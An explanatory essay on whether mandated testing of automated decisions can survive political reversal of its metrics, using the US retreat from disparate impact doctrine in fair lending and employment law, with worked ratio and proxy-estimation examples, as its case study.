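# Can AI evaluation regimes survive political reversal of their underlying metrics?

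## What is an evaluation regime, and what does it mean to reverse its metric?

An AI evaluation regime is a system of required testing for automated decisions. A legislature or regulator requires a lender, employer, insurer or AI model developer to measure how a system behaves, and attaches a consequence to the result. Each test measures a quantity that someone chose as worth measuring, such as the gap between two groups' loan approval rates, or how often a chatbot gives useful help with building a weapon. Most political argument about testing is about its cost and strictness. Occasionally a government goes further and declares that the quantity itself should not count.

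The United States government has reversed its position on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it does unjustified harm to a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex, even if no one intended the harm. The federal regulation on credit discrimination recognised the doctrine from 1977, and lenders built testing programmes around it. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to abandon the doctrine as far as possible, and a 2026 rule removed it from the credit regulation. Whether such testing can survive the rejection of its purpose depends a good deal on how its parts fit together and which laws support them.

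### The parts of a regime

An evaluation regime has six parts. The norm is the value or legal rule that makes a number matter; in lending, it is the rule against unjustified disparities between groups. The metric is the quantity the test computes, and the threshold is the level at which the result counts as a problem. Somebody has to hold the data, which for a test of racial disparity means knowing or estimating each applicant's race. The firm, an outside auditor or a government examiner has to run the test. A bad result has to have a consequence, such as a lawsuit, a fine or an order to change the model.

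Reversal means a political or legal decision that the norm or the metric is no longer legitimate. A regulator who loosens a threshold because too many harmless products fail has not reversed anything, nor has a legislature that cuts the inspection budget to save money. But a government that has rejected a norm can start by targeting any of the six parts, not just the norm.

US employment law provides a clear case of political action against the data behind a metric. From 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, required companies with at least 100 employees to report the make-up of their workforce every year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the commission's Republican majority voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the reports. The commission's chair,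 Andrea Lucas, argued that the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination". Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The statute against job discrimination did not change when the commission ended the requirement in December, in another 2–1 vote reported by Hsu (2026) in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*.

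A more ambiguous example comes from lending. In May 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces most federal consumer credit rules, changed which lenders must report data on small-business loans and which data points they must include. In a summary reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency gives simplicity and better data as its reasons. This change could be an ordinary adjustment or a quiet reversal, and the text of the rule alone is not enough to tell which.

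The consequence can also change, and even reverse. Under EEOC guidelines from 1979, an employer that examined its own hiring, found a disparity and took affirmative action in response could cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines if someone sued. The EEOC rescinded the guidelines in June 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that employers had lost this defence. Acting on a test result, which used to give an employer some protection, now carries a risk.

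### Two theories of discrimination

American law has two theories of discrimination, and they call for different kinds of evidence. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) defines disparate treatment in lending as conditioning a credit decision directly on a protected characteristic, and disparate impact as a neutral rule having an impermissible effect on a protected group. Examiners looking for disparate treatment need to know what went into a decision and why, while those looking for disparate impact have to measure outcomes.

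The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without it. Critics of the doctrine now read the case more narrowly. They point out that the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day the 1964 statute took effect, so it may have discriminated deliberately.

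A lender's reason for using a proxy determines whether the use is disparate treatment. A lender who puts postcodes into a model because they track race is engaging in disparate treatment. If the lender uses postcodes because they predict default, and they also track race, only the disparate impact theory applies. The 2026 credit rule keeps liability in the first case and removes it in the second.

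Claims about automated systems often fall under disparate impact, because nobody can show intent in a model. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a software company whose AI hiring tool allegedly screened out older, disabled and Black candidates. The law firm Potomac Law reported that the court dismissed the disparate treatment claim for lack of evidence of intent and let the disparate impact claim go forward.

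### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Courts developed the procedure in employment cases and later applied it to housing and credit. Its clearest statement is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, as Congress amended it in 1991.

1. The person complaining must demonstrate that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
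3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

Under the old commentary to the credit regulation, a practice with a disproportionate negative effect might be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect.

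Much depends on how hard each step is to meet, which the wording leaves open to interpretation. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, leaving the worker to disprove it. Congress overrode that part of the ruling two years later. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, offered a reading of the second step that is much more lenient toward employers. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. It also requires the complainant to prove that an alternative would be equally effective, taking cost into account. This reading keeps all three steps, but few complainants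 would succeed under it.

### An invented lender

Take a lender that receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its model approves 600 from A and 450 from B, so the approval rates are 60 per cent and 45 per cent. The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured or comparison group:

0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

A common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning. To reach 0.80, this lender would have had to approve 480 applicants from group B, 30 more than it did. Lenders who apply the rule are borrowing it from hiring, where federal agencies set it out in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

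A ratio of 0.75 does not establish a violation. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a theory of liability. Small samples can also produce low ratios by chance. For example, if one group has 12 approvals out of 20 and the other has 9 out of 20, the ratio is 0.75, but chance could easily produce that gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group at the same approval rates, the gap would be more than six standard errors, too large for chance to explain.

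The gap can arise even if the lender pays no attention to group. Suppose it approves 75 per cent of applicants with low debts and 25 per cent of those with high debts. If 700 of the A applicants and 400 of the B applicants have low debts, the lender approves 525 + 75 = 600 from A and 300 + 150 = 450 from B. The whole gap appears although the lender treats people with similar debts identically, so there is no disparate treatment. A complainant could still pass the first step, at least on the traditional reading, by naming the debt rule as the practice responsible. On the Office of Legal Counsel's stricter view of causation, a defendant could answer that an outside factor, the difference in debts, caused the gap. If the complainant passed the first step, the lender would then defend the rule by showing that debt predicts default.

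At the third step, the complainant might produce another model that approves 590 from A and 500 from B, a ratio of about 0.85, with the same expected losses. If that model costs no more to run, the lender is at serious risk of losing, much more because the second model exists than because the original ratio was 0.75.

A ratio above the threshold also proves little. If a lender approves 96 per cent of group A and 84 per cent of group B, the ratio is 0.875, comfortably above the threshold, yet the lender refuses group B four times as often as group A.

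### The layers a testing duty can rest on

A duty to test may rest on several layers of law at once, and different people control each. The speeds below are rough.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states by amendment; the Supreme Court by interpretation | Decades for an amendment; a single decision for a new interpretation |
| Statute | Congress; courts by interpretation | Usually years |
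| Regulation | The agency, normally after public notice and comment | Months to a few years |
| Guidance | The agency's leaders | Days to months |
| Supervisory practice | The agency's leaders | Days, sometimes without announcement |
| State law | Each state's legislature, courts and regulators | A legislative session or more, state by state |
| Contract | The parties; a court, for a settlement it oversees | At renewal, or whenever the parties agree |

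The Constitution does not require disparate impact testing. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a neutral law does not violate equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. Opponents of the doctrine argue that the Constitution forbids it, because firms afraid of liability will use race in their decisions to keep their numbers even. The Court declined to decide that question in 2009.

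Statutes are slow to amend, but courts can change how they are read. For decades courts applied a provision of the Voting Rights Act to discriminatory results, but in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Supreme Court read it as reaching only cases with a strong inference of intent. Discrimination statutes also differ in how firmly they support disparate-impact claims. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims. The Court has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers credit of every kind, allows them too. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so without deciding. For non-mortgage credit, the explicit federal basis for disparate-impact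 testing was therefore Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA.

Old regulations can change quickly. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, traces the effects test (credit law's term for disparate impact) to 1977 and finds the wording largely unchanged until 2026. The CFPB's removal of the test took effect just over eight months after it was proposed. An agency can move faster still with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the usual round of comments. The federal personnel office used one to strip references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations by 31 July, seven weeks after the Justice Department opinion, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC's 1979 guidelines lapsed a week after the agency rescinded them.

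Supervision, the routine inspection of firms without a complaint or suspicion, is even looser. The CFPB once issued a bulletin reaffirming that it would apply disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. By spring 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency was telling Congress that it had stopped, although the amended regulation had not yet taken effect.

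State law and contracts are partly outside the federal government's control. Several large states allow claims based on effects, some of them through private lawsuits. A private right of action lets injured people sue without waiting for an agency, so a norm also has enforcers whom no president can reassign. Contracts can require a firm to keep testing after the law stops requiring it, but the government can quickly drop such a condition from its own grants and purchases.

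### Three strengths of reversal

In the mildest reversal, officials stop enforcing the metric but leave the law in place. A president can do about that much alone. Potomac Law notes that an executive order can lower the priority of disparate impact cases but cannot override a statute or a court's precedent. The hypothetical lender still has a ratio of 0.75 and could still lose a lawsuit over it. Federal examiners no longer ask for the ratio, but the next administration could have them start again almost at once.

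A stronger reversal withdraws the metric's authorisation. The 2026 credit rule did this for ECOA by stating that the act does not provide for the effects test. Such a change does not forbid a lender from computing the ratio. Some firms asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using proxy methods, which estimate race or ethnicity from a name and address when the lender has not recorded it. The agency declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. If the invented lender makes car loans, the ratio no longer has legal weight under the federal credit regulation, but if it makes mortgages, the ratio still has legal weight under the Fair Housing Act.

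In the most extreme reversal, officials treat using the metric as unlawful. The case they rely on most is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel built on this in 2026, arguing that even a neutral change amounts to intentional discrimination if the motive is to alter the racial balance. The lender's alternative model approves 50 more people from group B and ten fewer from group A. A lender who adopts it to narrow the gap has arguably given applicants in group A a legal claim, with its own test report as evidence.

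Even this opinion does not ban measuring disparate impact. The same lawyers accept statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and they would still allow liability where an employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A firm probably could not look for such an alternative without first measuring the disparity. The opinion also does not bind the courts, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII. A firm may be sued by different parties for ignoring its ratio or for acting on it.

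## How did disparate impact enter US fair lending, and how was it contested before 2025?

ECOA, as Congress passed it in October 1974, covered only discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. Neither version included language about the effects of a lender's practices. The act's central sentence makes it unlawful for a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on one of the listed grounds.

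The effects test came from the committees that considered the 1976 amendments. The Senate committee reported that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and that employment cases such as *Griggs* should guide them. A House committee's report had referred to *Griggs* more vaguely in 1975. The Federal Reserve Board (1976), which then wrote the credit rules, proposed a revised Regulation B in July 1976. In the final 1977 text, reproduced by NCLC, the Board wrote that the act's legislative history "indicates that the Congress intended an 'effects test' concept". The Board's staff added a longer commentary in 1985, citing both committee reports.

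The regulation therefore relied on committee reports that had no basis in the act's wording. Neither chamber of Congress votes on committee reports, and the president does not sign them.

### The argument over the missing words

In *The ECOA Discrimination Proscription and Disparate Impact*, the lawyers Cubita and Hartmann (2006) set out a detailed case against the effects test. Their firm had defended GMAC, General Motors' car-loan company, in a credit discrimination suit. They compared ECOA with Title VII, the employment statute behind *Griggs*, which has two relevant paragraphs. The first forbids an employer to discriminate against a person because of race. The second forbids classifying employees in ways that would deprive them of opportunities or "otherwise adversely affect" their status. The Supreme Court tied disparate impact to the second, and ECOA has a counterpart only to the first.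 They argued that Congress knew about *Griggs* by 1974 and could have copied the second paragraph if it had wanted the same result. They added that committee reports from 1975 and 1976 are poor evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 1974.

That last point is weaker for race than for sex. Congress first banned racial discrimination in credit through the 1976 amendments, so the Senate report accompanied the ban itself. The argument from comparing the two statutes is harder to rebut. Procaccini (2013) argued that courts should read a discrimination statute as a whole, including its history, its purpose and the view of the agency that administers it. Read this way, he argued, ECOA prohibits disparate impact. NCLC adds that Congress amended ECOA repeatedly and left the effects test in place each time.

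The disagreement is mostly about how much a committee's stated intention should count when the statute is silent. Lower courts that allowed disparate impact claims under ECOA had generally relied on the committee reports and the regulation without examining the statute's text. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court was giving more weight to statutory wording. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), it held that private parties could not sue under a disparate impact regulation when the underlying statute banned only intentional discrimination. By then, the legal support for the effects test had weakened, although the test's wording had not changed.

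### Mortgage data and the Boston study

The data came from a separate law. Community activists complained in the 1970s that banks had marked off parts of cities where they would not lend. Congress responded with the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), which made banks report how many mortgages they granted in each area. These figures were of limited use because they covered only approved loans and included nothing about the applicants. Congress amended the act in 1989 to make lenders report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the lender approved the loan.

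The first such data, for 1990, came out in October 1991. Lenders had turned down Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. In Boston, they had rejected high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones. Lenders answered that the data left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing information. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, asked 131 lenders for 38 further facts about every Black and Hispanic applicant and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. They ended up with 3,062 usable applications. Lenders had rejected 28 per cent of the minority applicants and 10 per cent of the white ones. The model treated the probability of denial as a function of five groups of variables:

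P(D) = f(F, R, L, T, C)

F is the applicant's ability to carry the loan, R is the risk of default, L is the lender's likely loss after a default, T is the terms of the loan, and C is personal characteristics such as race. If lenders ignored race, and if the other variables captured everything else they considered, race should add nothing to the prediction.

Race still helped predict denials after the extra variables were included, though they reduced the ratio of minority to white denial rates from 2.7 to about 1.6. By the model's estimate, lenders would reject 17 per cent of minority applicants with the same finances and properties as white applicants, compared with 11 per cent of the white applicants. The coefficient on race was five times its standard error, and the pattern held at both large and small lenders. Lenders approved 97 per cent of minority applicants with flawless records.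 But fewer than one applicant in five had a flawless record, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook the flaws of white applicants.

The gap that remained between applicants with similar finances in the study by Munnell and colleagues points towards disparate treatment rather than disparate impact. A disparate impact claim would concern the part of the original gap that debts and credit histories explained, and would depend on whether lenders were justified in using those criteria. Munnell and colleagues did not try to settle that question. They noted that little was known about how applicants' characteristics related to repayment, so their model described what lenders considered, not what they should consider.

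The study mattered more for how regulators looked for discrimination. An examiner who reads files one at a time will nearly always find a flaw that could justify a denial, and a pattern of discrimination appears only when many files are compared. Two of the original researchers, Browne and Tootell (1995), reported that federal supervisors had changed their fair lending examinations in response to the study.

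The disclosures and the study coincided with a firmer federal position. In April 1994 the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve, the housing department and several other agencies declared in a joint policy statement that ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The statement showed that the agencies agreed, but gave the effects test no new basis in statute.

### What the study's critics attacked

Critics of the Boston study disputed its measurements. Few needed to argue that unequal treatment was acceptable, because they denied that the researchers had found any.

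The critics' most persistent argument was that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they approved should default less often than white borrowers. Foreclosure rates in Boston's white and minority neighbourhoods were similar, so the critics concluded that lenders had not discriminated. Browne and Tootell replied that average default rates are weak evidence of the standard applied to borderline applicants. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with a default risk of up to 5 per cent but minority applicants only up to 4 per cent. If 80 per cent of its white borrowers have a risk of 1 per cent and the rest 4.5 per cent, the white average is 1.7 per cent. If 20 per cent of its minority borrowers have a risk of 1 per cent and the rest 3.5 per cent, the minority average is 3 per cent. The minority borrowers default more often, although the lender was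 stricter with them. The Boston figures also counted foreclosures by neighbourhood, without recording the owner's race.

The complaints about data errors were more serious. According to Reason's *Regulation* (1994), David Horne reported that examiners had found errors in 58 per cent of the applications that lenders had denied but the model had predicted they would approve. Errors would be expected to be more common where the lender's decision differed from the model's prediction, so this figure is not an error rate for the whole sample. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, found that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once they removed the worst irregularities. Browne and Tootell had maintained that most of the supposed errors were not errors, and that the real ones did not affect the result.

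Bostic (1997), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, reanalysed the data, found significant racial differences only among marginal applicants, and took this to refute the claim that discrimination was general. The result also fits the original finding that lenders treated flawless applicants alike. The evidence for a racial gap among marginal applicants therefore seems fairly good, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers clean the data.

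Any lender can still object that a variable is missing, because no list of variables can rule out every omission. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025), by the litigation consultancy Cornerstone Research, raises this objection to current HMDA data, with recent bankruptcies as the missing variable.

### Car loans and the proxy method

The first reversal to get through Congress concerned car loans. Buyers often borrow through the dealer. The lender quotes the dealer a rate based on the buyer's credit, and the dealer can charge a higher rate and keep some of the difference, called dealer reserve. In March 2013 the CFPB issued a bulletin warning lenders that they could be liable under ECOA if they let dealers set these markups and minority buyers ended up paying more. That December, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally, one of the largest car lenders, to pay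 consumers $80 million (*The regulatory landscape for indirect auto lenders after Ally*).

Neither the agencies nor Ally knew which borrowers belonged to minority groups. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race outside mortgage lending, so the CFPB estimated it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the technique, which has the name Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The agency looked up each surname in a census list that gives the racial make-up of people with that name. It then adjusted those percentages according to where the person lived, using Bayes' theorem:

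P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

In *Fair Lending*, Baines and Courchane (2014) use the example of a person named Johnson in one Washington census tract. Nationally, 33.8 per cent of Johnsons are Black and 61.6 per cent are white. The tract is home to 3.689 of every 100,000 Black adults in the country and 1.714 of every 100,000 white adults.

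- Black: 0.338 × 3.689 = 1.247
- White: 0.616 × 1.714 = 1.056
- All other groups together: 0.136

The probability that this Johnson is Black is 1.247 ÷ 2.439, or about 51 per cent, up from 34 per cent without the address. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites later work by Greengard and Gelman on the bias this assumption introduces.

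The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it knew the applicant's race. In 95 per cent of random pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, the method gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black. It was less accurate on totals, estimating that 7.5 per cent of applicants were Black when the true figure was 6.2 per cent, an overcount of about a fifth. It overcounted Hispanic applicants by 4 per cent.

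Some lenders assigned a person to a group only if the probability reached a cut-off such as 80 per cent. In the CFPB's sample, that rule undercounted Hispanic applicants by 25 per cent. It missed 35 per cent of the people who had reported being Hispanic, and about 13 per cent of those it labelled Hispanic were not. The CFPB used the probabilities directly in its own analysis, without cut-offs.

In a study commissioned by AFSA, the lenders' trade association, Baines and Courchane argued that the proxy method was less accurate for car buyers than for the general population. Black households made up 13 per cent of all households in 2012 but only 6 per cent of those financing a new car, so census figures would label too many new-car buyers as Black. The problem did not apply to used cars, where the share was 14.4 per cent. They analysed 8.2 million contracts and concluded that proxy errors and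 business factors largely explained the differences in markup.

Errors of this kind can understate or exaggerate a disparity. Random mislabelling shrinks the measured gap. Suppose dealers charge Black buyers 0.20 percentage points more than white buyers. If 75 per cent of the people labelled Black and 5 per cent of those labelled white are actually Black, the measured gap is (0.75 − 0.05) × 0.20 = 0.14 points. The measured gap can be too large if the white buyers labelled Black pay more for some other reason, such as living where car loans are expensive. Overcounting Black buyers also inflates the number of people who appear to be owed money.

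The method was most open to challenge when used for compensation, because a settlement has to pay particular people. Marc Elliott, the RAND researcher who led its development, said that it was designed for studying large groups and that guessing one person's race was "an inherently harder question", according to a report relayed by Auto Finance News. Baines and Courchane wanted recipients to certify that they belonged to a protected group.

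Critics in Congress also disputed how borrowers were compared. Congressional reports suggested comparing only buyers with similar credit who had borrowed similar amounts from the same dealer at about the same time. The choice of comparison affects who is responsible for a gap. If Black buyers tend to use dealers who mark up everyone's loans heavily, a gap appears across the lender's whole portfolio but not within each dealer. A lender that buys loans from thousands of dealers would also have few pairs of buyers who match so closely.

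On 21 May 2018, President Trump signed Congress's resolution disapproving the bulletin. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency cannot reissue a disapproved rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law authorizing it, so the next administration could not restore the bulletin on its own.

The reversal was durable but narrow. AFSA (2018) acknowledged a month later that Regulation B and an earlier CFPB bulletin on lending discrimination were still in effect, and that both recognised the effects test. The campaign had focused on faulty estimates and the treatment of dealers, so members of Congress could oppose the bulletin without voting against the norm. The facts also remained in dispute after the vote. When a newer study by Lanning used the same proxy and again found disparities, AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) repeated the objection that proxies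 can be flawed.

### The housing rule and *Inclusive Communities*

In housing, the dispute was over whether disparate impact should be prohibited and how hard a violation should be to prove. In February 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a rule confirming that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact and setting out who has to prove what at each step. Insurers challenged the rule in court.

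Two years later, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A non-profit group had accused a Texas agency of directing too many tax credits for low-income housing to Black inner-city areas and too few to white suburbs. The Court relied on the act's wording and purpose, its own earlier readings of similar language in other statutes, and Congress's decision to amend the act in 1988 without rejecting the appeals courts' unanimous acceptance of such claims.

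The Fair Housing Act bans actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race, a phrase that refers to results. ECOA has no equivalent phrase, which helps those who think it covers only intentional discrimination. However, the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending also lacks the phrase, and the Court still treated that section as covering effects. Supporters of the effects test can argue that ECOA should be read the same way.

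The Court also limited the doctrine by requiring "robust causality", meaning that a complainant cannot rely on a statistical disparity alone and must identify a policy that caused it. Defendants must have room to explain the valid interest their policies serve, and the doctrine should remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". The majority warned that broader liability could push defendants towards racial quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. It wanted judges to design race-neutral remedies where possible.

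HUD and its critics then disagreed about whether the 2013 rule already respected these limits. In September 2020, under the first Trump administration, HUD issued a replacement that made claims harder to bring, and said the change implemented the Court's decision. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new rule on 25 October, before it took effect. President Biden told HUD to reconsider it in January 2021, and HUD formally reinstated the 2013 standard in March 2023. Public comments give some idea of how political the subject had become. The proposal behind the 2013 rule drew 96 comments, and the 2019 proposal to rewrite it drew about 45,758 (HUD, 2026).

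The 2020 rule never governed a case. Under *Inclusive Communities*, HUD could adjust the burdens of proof but could not abolish a claim that the Court had found in the statute. HUD's 2026 proposal to delete its rule would therefore leave the claim in place. No comparable Supreme Court ruling supported the effects test in Regulation B.

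## What did the federal government dismantle in 2025 and 2026, and in what order?

The CFPB stopped looking for disparate impact more than a year before it changed the rule that recognised it. On 16 April 2025 the agency's leadership sent staff a memo with new priorities for inspections and lawsuits. The memo called for half as many examinations and limited when the agency would act on statistical evidence. According to the text reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *The CFPB*, the agency would no longer examine or sue a lender for racial bias "based solely on statistical evidence" or on stray remarks, and would pursue only cases with "proven actual intentional racial discrimination and actual identified victims".

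The hypothetical lender with an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 would have had little to fear from an agency following those instructions. The memo also made disparate treatment harder to find. Supervisors had concluded from the Boston mortgage study that unequal treatment often becomes visible only when an examiner compares many files. An agency that requires proof of intent and will not act on statistics alone gives up one of the main ways of finding that proof. Banking Dive noted that most fair lending cases have no direct evidence of intentional discrimination, and quoted David Silberman, a former CFPB associate director, who was "not sure what is left of fair lending supervision or enforcement".

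A week later, on 23 April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It gave the agencies responsible for credit and housing 45 days to review every pending case that relied on disparate impact, and gave all agencies 90 days to review existing consent judgments and permanent injunctions. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) adds that the Attorney General was to repeal or amend every regulation under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act that contemplated disparate impact. Title VI bans racial discrimination by recipients of federal money.

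That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its fair lending handbook and told examiners to stop asking banks for their own analyses of it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised its examination manual in August. Neither agency had to consult the public. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* treats these deletions as part of the same campaign as the credit rule that followed.

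### The Title VI and housing rules

The Justice Department removed the disparate impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. It skipped public comment by relying on an exemption for rules about grants, and the change took effect on publication. Few lenders noticed, because the regulations applied to recipients of the department's grants. But the episode is an example of a norm with only one enforcer. Private parties had been unable to sue under those regulations since *Sandoval* in 2001, so once the department withdrew them, nobody else could bring those disparate impact claims.

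The Fair Housing Act is in a much stronger position. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact rule and leave the subject to the courts. Without the rule, which sets out who has to prove what, lawyers would have to work that out from judicial decisions. Tenants, borrowers and fair housing groups could still sue, because the claim rests on the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*, not on HUD's rule.

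### The CFPB's reading of the credit statute

The CFPB (2025) published its proposal to amend Regulation B on 13 November 2025 and allowed 30 days for comment, a period that included Thanksgiving. It received about 64,500 comments, most opposed. In American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center, a former CFPB adviser, objected that the agency had spent less than five months considering them. The CFPB replied that the number and detail of the comments proved people had enough time. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, without changing the substance of the proposal, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

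Critics of the 2013 car-loan bulletin had mostly attacked the measurements. In 2026 the CFPB argued instead that ECOA had never authorised the effects test, so it did not need to show that adverse impact ratios were inaccurate or that testing had done more harm than good. When commenters sent evidence that discrimination persisted and that intent is especially hard to prove in automated models, the CFPB answered that "policy cannot override the law". It also raised the policy concern that fear of liability might lead lenders to take race into account, or to avoid new methods, including AI models, that would widen access to credit.

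The legal argument starts from ECOA's ban on discriminating "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed grounds. Cubita and Hartmann had contrasted this plain ban with the extra wording about effects in Title VII. The CFPB drew the same contrast with the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which has one paragraph with a plain ban and another with the extra wording. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a plurality of the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the second paragraph but not the first.

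*Inclusive Communities* was the most awkward precedent for the CFPB because the Fair Housing Act's mortgage section is also a plain ban. The CFPB answered that the Court had barely explained why that section covers effects, beyond citing *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979). *Harris* concerned a school aid law that disqualified districts if their practices resulted in the disproportionate dismissal of minority teachers, or if they "otherwise engaged in discrimination". The Court applied an effects standard to the second phrase because it was so closely connected to the first.

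The CFPB found a similar connection in the Fair Housing Act. Its section on mortgages exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. An appraiser who marks down a house because of the local schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless the section covered effects. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, all excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes or using age in a statistically sound scoring system. They therefore don't imply that the act covers anything more.

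This reading is careful but has one weakness. The CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it first wrote the mortgage section. The exemption is therefore evidence of what a later Congress believed, and the CFPB gives such evidence little weight when interpreting ECOA. Its best answer is that Congress enacted the appraiser exemption, while the later evidence about ECOA is largely about what Congress declined to do.

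### The reply from history and the courts

Some commenters also defended the effects test by arguing that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" refers to consequences, since the Court used it in *Griggs* and the Americans with Disabilities Act uses it too. The CFPB pointed out that the disability statute, unlike ECOA, bans standards that "have the effect of discrimination" in a separate provision.

Others cited ECOA's clause on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider to what extent a lender's violation was intentional. They argued that if some violations are unintentional, the act must cover more than deliberate discrimination. The CFPB answered that the clause might refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. A simpler answer is that lenders can accidentally violate ECOA's routine requirements, such as giving rejected applicants a statement of reasons. The clause therefore has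 a use even if the ban on discrimination covers only intentional acts.

The legislative history gives defenders more support. One commenter described a hearing on the bill that became the 1974 act, when Congress was considering defining "discriminate" as making "any invidious distinction". A witness warned that "invidious" might imply intent and so fall short of the *Griggs* standard, and the subcommittee dropped the definition. Unlike the later committee reports, this evidence dates from the writing of the 1974 act, but it is still weak because a subcommittee can drop a definition for many reasons.

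Commenters added that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. In 1996, Congress gave lenders legal incentives to test themselves and correct any problems they found. NCLC describes the record as 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators, including the CFPB under the three previous administrations.

That description is somewhat generous about the courts. Nine federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act by the time Congress amended it in 1988. Only two have accepted it under ECOA, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Other courts have merely assumed that the theory applies, including the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which noted in 2006 that ECOA has no effects language. That court would hear any appeal in the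 first lawsuit against the rule.

### The end of deference to agencies

For forty years, federal judges generally accepted the responsible agency's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best meaning of a statute for themselves.

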